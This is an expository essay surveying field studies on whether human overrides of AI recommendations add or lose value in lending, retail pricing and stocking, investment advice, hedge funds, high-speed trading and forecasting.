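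On July 1, 2024, the company began to evaluate officers on the default rate of their recent loans as well as the number they approved, with equal weight on each. Before then, it had no formal policy, and the number of approvals mattered most.

The loss from favoritism toward borrowers from the officer's own province fell from 1.57 points to 0.31, and the remaining loss may be zero. Soft information became more valuable, with the gain from family support rising from 0.20 points to 0.79. This suggests that officers could already judge such information but had little reason to do it carefully.

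But other losses grew. The loss on loans to borrowers with other debts rose from 1.32 points to 1.72, and officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before. The busiest hours, which previously had no loss, now had one of 0.60 points. Officers who are held responsible for defaults may trust their own judgment more and the AI's less, even when the AI is better.

The company did not introduce the policy at random, and it separated the lending department from the sales department around the same time, so the policy may not explain all of the changes that followed. But better forecasting is an unlikely explanation for the fall in favoritism, since the officers had an AI recommendation in both halves of the year. Some of the loss from overrides comes from what the organisation rewards, and a more accurate AI won't remove that part.

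### A slider for suppliers

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, used a randomised experiment to avoid the problem of loan size. They studied 428 companies that lend to business customers by letting them pay for goods later. Each company subscribed to a service that used a neural network to predict late payment, score every customer and recommend a credit limit.

At the end of November 2018, the service gave half of the companies a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down and told them to use their expertise and private information. The other half still saw only the recommendation. Over the next three months, the gap between actual credit and the AI's recommendation grew 18% more in the slider group. Total lending in the slider group did not rise relative to the other group, so these companies mostly moved credit from some customers to others, making many small cuts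 and a few large increases.

The slider group's customers then improved more in payment behaviour and credit scores. The improvement in credit risk came only from private firms with no public accounts and no social media presence. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with a social media account. Human discretion was therefore useful where the AI had little data, as one would expect if the value of discretion comes from private information.

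Where several suppliers competed for a customer, the slider group's credit risk got worse but its future sales orders rose. A supplier may have been right to risk a late payment to win an order, even though the override looks like a mistake when judged by late payments, which the AI had learned to predict. Costello and colleagues could not observe the incentives of the people who moved the slider, so they can't say whether the companies gained or only their sales staff did.

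The experiment compares more discretion with less, so it does not test advice against delegation. Even companies without the slider could depart from the recommendation to some extent, and before the experiment actual credit differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. Three months is also a short period, and Costello sat on the service's advisory board.

The average company had over 7,000 customers, far too many for anyone to reconsider each month. With a slider set to the AI's figure, staff can leave most limits alone and change only those where they know something the AI doesn't. This is close to exception review, but a person chooses the exceptions. It keeps volume loss small while still using staff's private information.

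### Showing officers the AI's reasons

People also need to recognize when the AI is wrong. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment at a lender whose algorithm was already very accurate. Only some of the staff who evaluated applications could see the main factors behind each recommendation.

Lu explained in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that seeing the factors did not make evaluators disagree with the algorithm much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its reasons seemed to contradict one another. For example, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant but cite her steady income and perfect repayment record. Evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

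Lu reports that the people and the algorithm together did better than either alone, wrongly rejecting fewer sound borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The gain came from a small number of cases, so it may be modest, and Lu gave no figures for its size.

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a separate experiment at an Asian microloan company, in which evaluators did better when they had both explanations and extensive information about the applicant. Explanations made no difference in most of the laboratory experiments, perhaps because participants had so little information to check them against. A loan officer with a full file can at least notice when an explanation doesn't fit it.

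### When the final say is worth paying for

A lender has to weigh the gains from good overrides against the losses from bad ones and the cost of the reviews. Suppose an officer interviews 100 applicants for $15,000 loans, at a cost of $60 each, and overrides the AI 12 times. Each good override gains $1,500 and each bad one loses $1,500. If nine are good and three are bad, the overrides gain $9,000 and the interviews cost $6,000, so the lender gains $3,000 overall. If the officer is trying to approve more loans and only six overrides are good, the overrides gain nothing and the lender loses the $6,000 spent on interviews.

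If loans are $3,000 and gains and losses are a fifth as large, even the careful officer adds just $1,800, and the lender loses $4,200. Giving an officer the final say on small loans can therefore cost more than it earns, even when the officer's judgment is excellent. This gives a lender another reason, besides volume, to let the AI decide them.

A larger loan justifies an interview only if the officer can learn something new from the borrower. The American underwriters mostly had the same facts as the program and combined them less well. The Chinese officers spoke to the borrower, and some suppliers had dealt with a customer for years. An officer who only rereads the file is likely to add little except override loss.

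Even when the officer learns something, the lender may not need to let her decide. She could record that the bakery's street has reopened and let the AI recalculate the risk and set the rate. This would keep much of the soft information and remove her chance to favor a friend or lower the rate to win a commission. But it would give her a reason to manipulate her notes, and the Chinese company already worries that its sales staff misrepresent applications to get them approved. The lender would then have to check the notes as carefully as it now has to check the overrides.

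## Stock orders and prices in retail

Retailers order stock and set prices thousands of times a week, and they soon learn from sales figures how each decision turned out. Some have run experiments in which the same software analyzes every product, but employees can overrule it only for some products or in some shops. Unlike the American car lender, which changed both the analysis and the authority to decide, these experiments change only the authority, so any difference in profit comes from the overrides.

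### Old parts and new parts

An American car-parts chain used software to recommend removing slow-selling parts from particular shops to free shelf space. The software forecast demand for each part in each shop from local car registrations, the weather and the part's history. The chain's buyers, who choose what the shops stock, rejected more than half of the recommendations, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021).

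*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the buyers were right to override the software. For each part, the chain followed the software in about 15% of shops, chosen at random, and followed the buyer in the rest. After 12 months, the overrides had reduced profit by 5.77% on the parts that the software had recommended removing. The effect on the whole chain's profit would have been smaller.

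Overrides increased profit on parts that were new to the market and reduced it on mature and declining ones. George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches, reports a gain of more than 23% on new parts. The overall result was negative because the vast majority of parts were mature or declining.

The buyers knew more than the software about new parts because of car warranties. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts from the manufacturers, so the chain sells few parts for new models and has little sales history for them. The manufacturers, which also supply the chain, can already see which parts are selling. The chain's buyers told the researchers that they talked to suppliers about such things all the time.

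The advisory share can't be calculated from this experiment because it had no group of buyers working without the software. If the software does better than unaided buyers, the share was below 1 overall and above 1 for new parts.

### What a manager sees

Forecasting software usually detects a change in demand only when it shows up in sales. A shop manager may hear of it sooner, for example when a local school announces a new uniform, and ordering early will then bring in sales that the shop would have missed. But seeing a rail of unsold coats in the stockroom every day may also persuade her to cut a price when there is good reason to keep it, as the software recommends.

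A buyer's knowledge is worth a lot when a product is new, because the software has little sales data to use. When the shop has sold a product for ten years, past sales already reflect most of what she knows, but unsold stock bothers her as much as it would with a new product. This would explain why the car-parts buyers helped with new parts and did harm with old ones.

The best evidence on how managers react to stock comes from the fashion chain Zara. At the end of each season, Zara holds a clearance sale of 10 to 12 weeks and usually changes prices every week. Caro and Gallien helped Zara build software that forecasts demand and works out which prices would bring in the most revenue. In a 2008 trial in Belgium and Ireland, the new process raised clearance revenue by about 6% (Caro and Gallien, 2011). Zara then introduced the software elsewhere but left the final decision to a manager for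 each country. Managers' pay rose with revenue, so Zara expected them to follow the recommendations.

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that in Zara's winter sale of 2010, managers accepted 61.0% of the software's recommended prices in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise ran them. When managers set a different price, it was usually lower than the software recommended. The median price cut was zero in the software's recommendations and almost 20% in the managers' decisions.

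Before the software arrived, managers usually cut a price if the stock would not sell out by the end of the sale at the current rate. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and four weeks to go. At €40 it sells 15 a week, so the stock would last nearly seven weeks, and a manager following this rule would cut the price. At €20 the shop would sell all 100 coats and take €2,000, which is €400 less than it would take by selling 60 coats at €40.

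The managers' decisions fit this rule. In countries with Zara's own shops, managers were about 0.9 percentage points more likely to depart from the recommendation for each additional week the stock would last. The software may have encouraged this, since its screen displayed stock and speed of sales as prominently as the old reports had.

Workload had opposite effects in countries with Zara-owned shops and countries with franchises. Each additional price to set within a product group made managers of Zara's own shops 2.6 percentage points more likely to depart from the software, perhaps because they fell back on an old habit of merging prices to save work. It made franchise managers 1.5 percentage points less likely to depart, though this estimate is weaker. Either response can lose money, because a busy manager may override or accept the software's prices without thinking.

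Zara tried to raise compliance by changing what managers saw on the screen. In 2011 it added a measure of revenue, which made no detectable difference. In 2012 it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and compliance in franchise countries rose by about 9.5 points relative to the other countries. The revenue measure apparently had little effect until managers had something to compare it with.

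Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. Compliance rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had complied least and fell by almost 5 among those who had complied most. Chance could explain some of this pattern, because extreme figures tend to move back towards the average. Even after both changes, managers accepted fewer than 70% of the recommendations on average.

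Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured compliance but did not estimate what each override gained or lost, so some overrides may have been wise. But the Zara managers' pay was tied to the right outcome, unlike that of the loan officers who earned commission or had approval targets. If most of the managers' overrides were mistakes, as the 2008 trial suggests, good incentives are not enough to prevent override loss.

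Managers also change automated stock orders. In a field experiment described in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, suggests that such changes may not be mistakes. Managers may have different incentives from the system, which is designed only to minimise costs, or may think that it is wrong. The researchers used the managers' changes to improve the system's design, so a retailer can learn from overrides even if it later stops allowing them.

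### Discretion for new products only

The car-parts result suggests letting buyers override the software only on new products. Suppose a chain makes 1,000 ordering decisions a month, 100 for new products and 900 for established ones. If the software decides alone, the chain earns an average of $10 per order on new products and $20 per order on established ones. Buyers free to override the software would change half the orders in each group, raising earnings by $8 per override on new products and lowering them by $2 per override on established ones.

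| Rule | New products | Established products | Total profit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No overrides | $1,000 | $18,000 | $19,000 |
| Overrides on everything | $1,400 | $17,100 | $18,500 |
| Overrides on new products only | $1,400 | $18,000 | $19,400 |

If managers working without the software would earn $17,000, the advisory share is 0.75 when they can override everything and 1.2 when they can override only the orders for new products. The restriction also cuts overrides from 500 a month to 50, which leaves managers more time to talk to suppliers.

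Such a rule does best whenever overrides help in one group and hurt in the other, whatever the sizes of the groups. It is hard to identify the groups and to notice when a product has moved from one to the other. The chain could keep ignoring a few overrides at random and compare the results, as the car-parts retailer did. The test would have to run long enough for managers to start using their discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports that when a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices, they began to do so only after two months.

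### Blocking the overrides that look bad

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, has tested a finer filter than a product's age. Its software sets a discount for each product in each country, which takes effect unless the manager of a category, such as men's outdoor sportswear, chooses a deeper one. The average category contains about 39,000 products, too many for anyone to approve every price in advance. Managers' overrides do need approval, but approvers review them in batches that can contain thousands of products and look only at the overall level of discount.

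*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, where category managers could override the software's prices. The researchers used Zalando's forecasts to predict the profit margin under the manager's price and under the software's price, and ranked the overrides by the difference. They then took the worse half, covering about 33,000 products in 12 countries, and blocked a random selection of those overrides for 15 days without telling the managers. Blocking raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%.

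The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. Among the products that managers had tried to discount, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. But blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, but the increase was not statistically significant.

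So a complete ban would have blocked good overrides along with bad ones. A retailer could instead block only the overrides that look poor according to its software's forecasts. But this filter uses the software's own forecasts to judge managers who disagree with them. If a manager has spotted a trend that the forecasts miss, a valuable override could be blocked because it accounts for that trend.

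The 237% gain is probably relative to a very small profit, and it comes from two weeks in which Zalando sold far fewer clothes. Many of the unsold clothes would have lost value by the end of the season, which could reduce the gain. Three of the four researchers also worked for Zalando. The finding that good and bad overrides cancel out on average is more believable than the size of either effect.

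Huelden and colleagues blame many of the bad overrides on the volume of work. A category manager sets one discount for all countries, because choosing a separate one for each would take too long. If a jacket needs a 10% discount in Sweden and 30% in Spain, she may set 30% in both and lose money on every jacket sold in Sweden.

Some of the good overrides may not come from private information. Zalando limits how far the software can move a price in a week, in case a forecast is badly wrong, but managers can go beyond that limit. Some overrides may have earned more only because managers were allowed to make a large change that the software would also have made without the limit. Zalando could capture that part of the gain by relaxing the limit when the manager and the forecast agree.

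### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment at a car-parts chain. Buyers could change the demand forecast the software used, but not the stocking decision it then made. This is similar to having loan officers report facts and letting the AI set the terms. Profit was 4.92% higher than when the software worked without the buyers' help.

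Under this arrangement, a buyer who hears from a supplier that a new sensor keeps failing can raise the forecast from 2,000 sales to 3,000. The software then decides which of the chain's thousands of shops should stock it, because the chain's data are a better guide to that than her memory. Information that only she has still affects every decision the software makes about the sensor.

New products can't easily account for the whole gain. According to Kesavan and colleagues, only 521 of the 17,476 products, or 3%, were in their growth stage. If those products earned about as much as the others, their profit would have had to rise by around 165% to lift the total by 4.92%. Buyers therefore probably improved the results for established products too. In the first experiment, they had failed to do so by overruling the software's decisions. Changing the forecast is therefore likely to be better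 than changing the decision, but the comparison doesn't prove it because the two experiments covered different decisions.

Kesavan and colleagues also warn that a more accurate forecast does not always increase profit. If a shop stocks one alternator whether it forecasts 0.8 or 1.1 sales a year, correcting the forecast from one figure to the other does not affect profit. A retailer that judges its buyers by forecast accuracy could therefore reward changes that do not make it more money.

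### Better models and bigger decisions

The experiments from 2024 and 2025 show that people could still increase profit when working with fairly recent forecasting systems. They don't show whether better models have made overrides more or less useful, because none gave the same managers a weaker model and then a stronger one. A more accurate model should leave fewer mistakes for people to correct on established products. It will help less with new products unless it also receives the information buyers get from suppliers.

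Retailers can restrict overrides by type of product because they make enough of them to measure their effect. If the effect of an override typically varies by $20 around the average, 400 overrides are enough to measure the average to within about $2. The chain in the example would make that many in a month. A company that chooses a site for a warehouse four times a year would need a century to make 400 choices, and it could learn little about the later ones from the early ones.

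Human knowledge is more valuable in choosing a warehouse site, as it is in stocking new products, because the software has few past cases to learn from. But the car-parts buyers had seen many new parts succeed or fail, while an executive who rarely chooses a site has had little chance to learn when to trust her own judgment. The 23% gain on new parts is therefore no guide to the value of her discretion. Mistakes are also more expensive, because a shop can restock a part the following week, but a company that builds a warehouse in the wrong town may have to use it for twenty years.

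## Investment advice, hedge funds and high-speed trading

In financial markets, the time available for a decision ranges from weeks to millionths of a second. A saver can take time to consider advice, and a fund manager often has hours or days, but a firm racing to buy at an outdated price has no time to get a person's approval. If only delay mattered, the advisory share would be close to 1 for savers and zero for the fastest traders. The evidence roughly fits that pattern, except that savers also have to be willing to take the advice.

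### A banker with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, compared two ways for a large German savings bank to advise its customers on investing in personal loans. In one, an AI produced the advice alone. In the other, a banker saw the AI's risk rating and had the final say over what the bank recommended.

The AI was a neural network trained on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. It used seven facts about each loan, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate, to predict whether the borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time. Twenty-seven bankers each assessed ten loans from the same seven facts, once before seeing the AI's risk rating and once after. The researchers picked two recommendations at random and paid €10 for each correct one, to encourage the bankers to take care.

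The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's 70% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that chance could easily explain. The only options were to invest or not, so one side was right whenever the two disagreed. For every 100 recommendations, a 3-point gap means that the AI was right in about 16 or 17 of the 30 disagreements and the banker in 13 or 14, which is only slightly worse than a coin toss.

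Yang and colleagues conclude that giving the banker the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice. But the study had only 27 bankers, so its result is also compatible with a loss of about 8 points. The bankers had little chance to improve on the AI because they had no private information. Unlike the loan officers at the Chinese lender, they never spoke to the borrowers.

### Advice that customers accept

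The researchers then tested the advice on customers visiting two of the bank's branches in autumn 2021. For each of ten loans, customers were given €100 to invest or keep. They decided once without advice and again with it, knowing that at least a tenth of them would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions.

One group received the AI's advice. Another received the advice that bankers had most often given after consulting the AI. A third received the same advice as the second, but presented as a banker's, with no mention of the AI. About 43 customers in each group gave usable answers.

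On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when they knew a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the gap was 15.5 percentage points after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers. Customers followed the bankers' advice at a similar rate whether or not they knew about the AI.

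The advice was right on seven of the ten loans whether or not a banker was involved, so customers who followed it more closely should have earned more. Yang and colleagues estimate that payoffs were 45% higher with a banker involved, but the gain in euros was probably much smaller. They measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to total losses. For example, a customer who keeps €100 nine times and loses everything the tenth time averages €90. Avoiding that one loss raises the average by 11%, but on a log scale the gain would be nearly 60%.

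A small difference in acceptance can push the advisory share above 1. Suppose the AI's own advice is worth 100 to a customer who follows it, the AI's advice as revised by a banker is worth 97, and advice from a banker without AI is worth 70. If customers always followed the advice, the share would be 27/30, or 0.9. If they follow the AI 68% of the time and either kind of banker 79% of the time, the values become 68, 76.6 and 55.3, and the share rises to about 1.7. The banker's revisions could make the AI's advice almost 14% less valuable before customers would do better with the AI alone.

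This gain differs from the gains from private information in earlier cases, because the banker adds nothing to the analysis. Yang and colleagues looked for the reason in a 2024 online experiment that gave everyone identical advice with a stated accuracy of 70%. Participants still followed it 7 points more often when a banker was involved. This happened mainly when they felt unsure of their own decisions, and the researchers link the effect to emotional trust in the banker. A belief that bankers were more accurate can't explain it, since participants guessed on average that a banker would be right less than 70% of the time.

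If customers respond to a banker's name, a bank could therefore get the same gain by having her approve advice she hasn't read. Her name would also make customers more likely to follow bad advice, so an advisory share above 1 is good for them only while the advice is good. Customers might come to trust the AI more as it becomes more accurate, which would shrink the banker's advantage.

In both arrangements, the customer made the investment decision. The bank had delegated to the AI only the choice of what to recommend. A customer who hands her savings to an automated manager has to trust it when she signs up, but doesn't have to approve each later decision.

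### Savers who approve each change

In 2017, a French asset manager launched a robo-adviser (an automated investment adviser) that leaves these later decisions to savers in employee savings plans. The saver answers questions about her finances and attitude to risk, and the robot proposes a mix of funds. If the mix later drifts too far from the target, the robot emails her an alert with a suggestion for restoring it. She can ignore the suggestion, but if she accepts it, the robot makes the trades.

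*Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions* (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) compared subscribers to a robo-adviser with people who had started to sign up but then declined. Subscribers' returns were about 2 percentage points a year higher. The paper calculates that subscribers would have gained only about another 0.025 points a year if the robot had restored their target mix automatically.

These figures give an advisory share of 2/2.025, or about 0.99. On the average balance of €34,811, advice was worth about €700 a year, and delegation would have added about €9. A portfolio usually drifts over weeks or months, so the saver loses little by taking a few days to answer an email.

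This comparison comes closer than most to holding the analysis fixed, because the same robot sets the target in both cases. But the automatic version was a simulation, and subscribers chose to sign up, so they may have been unusually willing to follow advice. Some of the 2 points may also come from taking more risk, since subscribers increased their holdings of shares. The gain barely changed when Bianchi and Brière adjusted for this, but the period was short and ended in June 2021. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose data they used.

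Subscribers were less likely to follow the robot when share prices fell sharply, in late 2018 and in February and March 2020. After such a fall, when savers are most frightened, the robot usually recommends buying shares to restore the target. Savers who ignore this advice miss gains if prices soon recover but avoid larger losses if prices keep falling.

Far more money may depend on whether people sign up. By November 2018, the service had been available to about 647,000 employees, and only 14,635 had subscribed. Bianchi and Brière couldn't test whether a fully automatic service would have attracted more or fewer people, but they cite experiments in which people were more willing to use an algorithm when they kept some control over it. If full automation deterred one subscriber in 80, the loss would cancel the additional return it earned for the rest.

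TSE Reflect's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025), an article from the Toulouse School of Economics, concludes that robo-advisers should educate savers rather than replace their judgment. The returns show that savers can keep the final say while giving up little return, but they are not evidence that savers learned anything. A saver who accepts every alert without thinking would earn slightly more than one who considers each alert.

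### Hedge funds that use AI

A hedge fund is a private investment fund, mostly for wealthy people and institutions, that can use many trading strategies. Its managers have more to gain from faster analysis than ordinary savers do, because rivals are looking for the same opportunities.

To measure how much AI helps, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) identified which funds used it in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, they used a language model to sort over 116,000 regulatory filings by how investment advisers used AI, from letting it drive investment decisions to mentioning it only as a risk. They linked the filings to job advertisements and also classified the strategy descriptions of 7,896 American hedge funds. They counted a fund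 as AI-driven only if its description explicitly mentioned AI techniques for making predictions and generating trading signals.

Before 2017, AI-driven funds outperformed other hedge funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month, or about 6 percentage points a year. In later years, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI-driven funds also did about 0.35 percentage points a month better than funds the same firms ran without AI, which suggests that the advantage didn't come only from better-run firms choosing AI.

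The advantage shrank by about 6 basis points each year. A likely explanation is that other traders learned to find the same opportunities, and prices adjusted before anyone could profit much from them. Weak latecomers lowering the average can't fully explain the decline, because the advantage faded for early adopters too.

*Trading with the Devil* (2025) found a similar decline in a trading strategy that used TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model. The researchers retrained the model every week on the latest 12 months of data, but the strategy's returns relative to risk still fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, with no sudden drop when either version of TimesFM became public. Two years of results from one model can't show whether growing competition or changing market conditions caused the decline, but they suggest that retraining alone doesn't preserve an advantage.

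This fading makes it harder to estimate an advisory share from funds' returns. If every fund has an equally good AI, none gains much over its rivals from the analysis, whether a person or the software makes the trades. The advisory share then becomes unstable, because there is so little to gain from delegation. A fund might still need AI to keep up with its rivals.

AI-driven funds are also a small group, making up about 2.7% of the hedge funds in the sample in 2023 and managing about $12 billion in 2024. An August 2025 version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* reported that their returns moved together more than those of other funds, but the 2026 version reports that they move together less. Both versions report the decline in outperformance.

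### More automated funds and more human ones

Grobys, Kolari and Niang (2022), in *Man versus machine*, sorted hedge funds into four groups by level of automation, which is closer to comparing them by whether people or machines make the decisions. The most automated group earned at least 50 basis points a month more than the group that relied most on people.

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) found a much smaller difference. It covered over 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014. In a systematic fund, a computer carries out the trading rules with little daily human involvement. In a discretionary fund, people make the daily decisions. The paper classified a fund as systematic if its description contained words such as "algorithm", "model" or "statistical", and as discretionary otherwise. Macro funds bet on broad movements in things like currencies and interest rates, while equity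 funds trade shares.

The table gives each group's yearly return after removing what investors could have earned from well-known sources, such as a general rise in share prices. Volatility measures how much the return varied. The last column is the return divided by the volatility.

| Funds | Return | Volatility | Return per point of volatility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Macro, systematic | 4.9% | 10.9% | 0.45 |
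| Macro, discretionary | 1.6% | 5.1% | 0.31 |
| Equity, systematic | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.34 |
| Equity, discretionary | 1.2% | 4.8% | 0.25 |

Systematic macro funds earned three times as much as discretionary ones but took about twice the risk. Harvey and colleagues describe performance as similar after adjusting for volatility, although the systematic funds are slightly ahead in both categories. All four researchers had worked for or advised Man Group, which runs systematic funds, so they had an interest in showing that investors were wrong to avoid such funds. They report only a modest difference, which somewhat eases the concern about bias.

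Many discretionary managers probably used computer analysis too. Among macro funds, the word "quantitative" appeared only 1.7 times as often in descriptions of systematic funds as in descriptions of discretionary ones. The comparison may therefore be partly between managers advised by computers and computers trading alone. If so, letting computers make the decisions added little on average. However, most of these funds used much older methods than today's AI.

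A hedge fund might attract more clients by giving a human manager the final say, even if that doesn't improve returns. Harvey and colleagues report that some of the largest investors in hedge funds partly or entirely avoided systematic ones, and suggest algorithm aversion as a reason. At the end of 2014, 31% of hedge funds were systematic, but they managed only 26% of the money.

### Holding the analysis fixed

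None of these comparisons is between groups of funds that use the same analysis and differ only in who decides. A fund that automates its trades usually also differs from other funds in its data, models, staff and markets. Most AI-driven funds, for example, follow macro strategies in assets that are easy to buy and sell. An AI-driven fund may also leave the final decision to a person, since the definition requires only that AI produce trading signals.

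Funds also choose whether to adopt AI and how to describe themselves. A firm might start an AI fund only where early tests look promising, or assign its best staff to it. Even a comparison with the firm's other funds would then overstate AI's contribution. Average returns also look too high if failed funds disappear from the data. Harvey and colleagues reduced this bias by including closed funds and leaving out returns from before a fund joined the database, since funds with poor early results may never join.

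There is better evidence that AI helps managers as an adviser. In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied hedge funds after the launch of ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT analyze companies' conference calls with investors, then measured how much its answers helped explain each fund's trades beyond what ordinary financial data could explain. By this measure, nearly 60% of hedge funds were using generative AI in 2024. Moving from the lower to the upper quarter of funds by reliance on AI was associated with an additional return of 2 to 4 percentage points a year.

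Trades that agreed with ChatGPT's signals earned an average of 2.57% a quarter, compared with 0.35% for trades that disagreed. These results leave out trades that the AI favored but no manager made, so they don't show what the AI would have earned alone or how much managers lost by overriding it. Sheng and colleagues inferred managers' use of AI from their trades. A survey of managers supports this measure, but a manager who reached the same view by reading the transcript would look the same in the trading data as one who used AI.

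The tool was available to everyone, but investment companies other than hedge funds did not benefit significantly, and hedge funds that had already hired AI specialists gained more than other hedge funds. People evidently still contributed something, though it may have been skill in using the AI rather than better final decisions.

A firm could directly measure the value of giving AI the authority to trade by splitting its money into two equal accounts that receive the same AI signals. Software would trade one account automatically, and a manager could veto trades in the other. Suppose the true difference in returns is half a percentage point a month. If the firm instead compared two unrelated funds, and the gap between their returns typically varied by 3 points a month, it would need about 12 years to distinguish the difference from chance. With shared signals, the gap might vary by only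 1 point a month, and 16 months would be enough.

### Races for outdated prices

Most of the decisions above leave time for a person to read a recommendation, but in a latency race the opportunity is gone before a person could see it.

Suppose a trader is offering 200 shares at £10.00 on one exchange when the price on another rises to £10.01. The £10.00 offer is now stale, meaning it no longer reflects the current price. The first firm to reach it can buy the shares for a penny less than they are worth and make £2, unless the seller withdraws the offer first. Every competing firm sees the same price change and knows how to respond, so the fastest takes the whole profit.

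Ordinary market data record the winner's trade in a race but not the losers' failed attempts. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses London Stock Exchange data that include those attempts. The data cover 350 large companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, contain 2.2 billion messages.

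The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British shares, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. The average race was worth only about £2, but races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races in stock markets worldwide are worth around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated this figure from one exchange, so it is much less certain than the length of the races.

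A person takes about a fifth of a second (200,000 microseconds) to press a key after seeing a light, which is at least 20,000 times the winner's usual lead in a high-speed trading race. A trader would therefore lose every race even with a perfect recommendation on her screen. AI that only advises on individual trades keeps none of its competitive value in these races.

Better software can't raise the share of value that high-speed trading keeps when a person has to approve each trade. The analysis is already trivial, since the firm only has to notice that one price has changed and another hasn't. Nearly all the value comes from the authority to act at once, whereas the robo-adviser's value came almost entirely from its advice.

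### What people still decide

People at a trading firm still choose which price differences to pursue, how large a trade can be and how much the firm can lose before the software must stop. They can take days to decide and use AI to analyze past races. Advice may keep most of AI's value in setting the strategy, even though it keeps none in the individual trade. Software that makes tens of thousands of trades a day under rules a person has approved is an extreme form of bounded delegation.

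The software also has to enforce the limits. Suppose a faulty program makes 1,000 trades a second and loses £2 on each. If a supervisor takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, the firm loses £60,000. An automatic loss limit of £5,000 would stop it after two and a half seconds. The supervisor still decides how much the firm can afford to lose and whether to restart the program.

Firms that don't want to race may still need to delegate some decisions. A firm that leaves offers open on an exchange can lose money whenever a price moves, so its software needs authority to withdraw them. In the London data, the six most active firms took about 80% of the offers traded in races but had posted only 42% of all the offers taken. Much of the racing was therefore these six firms taking outdated offers from everyone else.

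Speed matters much less to a long-term investor. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races between high-speed traders cost other traders about half a basis point, or roughly £50 on a £1 million trade. If a pension fund's managers spend a week deciding whether to buy a company's shares, that cost is small compared with what the fund could lose by choosing the wrong company. The fund can keep people in charge of its investments without losing much to high-speed traders.

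The need for such speed also depends on the exchange's rules. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so even a microsecond's lead can win the whole profit. Aquilina and colleagues discuss an alternative called frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders over a short interval and processes them together. They estimate that ending the races would reduce investors' trading costs, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. If the interval were a tenth of a second, firms would gain nothing by acting a few microseconds sooner, but a person would still be too slow to approve each trade.

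## Intelligence analysis, military targeting and missile defence

Intelligence analysts give advice. An analyst might tell a minister that a neighbouring country will probably test a missile this month, and the minister decides how to respond. If the agency let an AI write the assessment without the analyst's approval, it would be delegating the advice, as the German savings bank did in one of its trials, but the minister would still decide. Armed forces use software to choose what to attack and to shoot down incoming missiles. Mistakes there can kill people directly, and the time for approval falls from days to seconds.

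### Forecasts by people and by AI

Intelligence agencies publish little about how often their analysts are right. Forecasting tournaments are the closest public test, because each question has a deadline and a definite answer.

In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast the answers to six questions. Some could consult a language model set up to advise like a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record). Others had one set up to be overconfident and ignore base rates (how often such events normally happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. People with either of the stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Without one question that had an outsized effect, the gain was 41% with the superforecaster assistant and 29% with the overconfident one.

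Even a deliberately bad adviser helped, so much of the gain may have come from the facts and arguments in the conversation rather than the model's own probabilities. The experiment can't be used to calculate an advisory share, because every participant had access to some AI and the comparison was between groups of people.

AI forecasters have improved greatly since then. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported that professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. AIs also came second and fifth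 among hundreds of entrants.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, warns that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. Luck plays a large part in who comes first over one season, and "level" means only that the institute found no statistically significant difference between the two.

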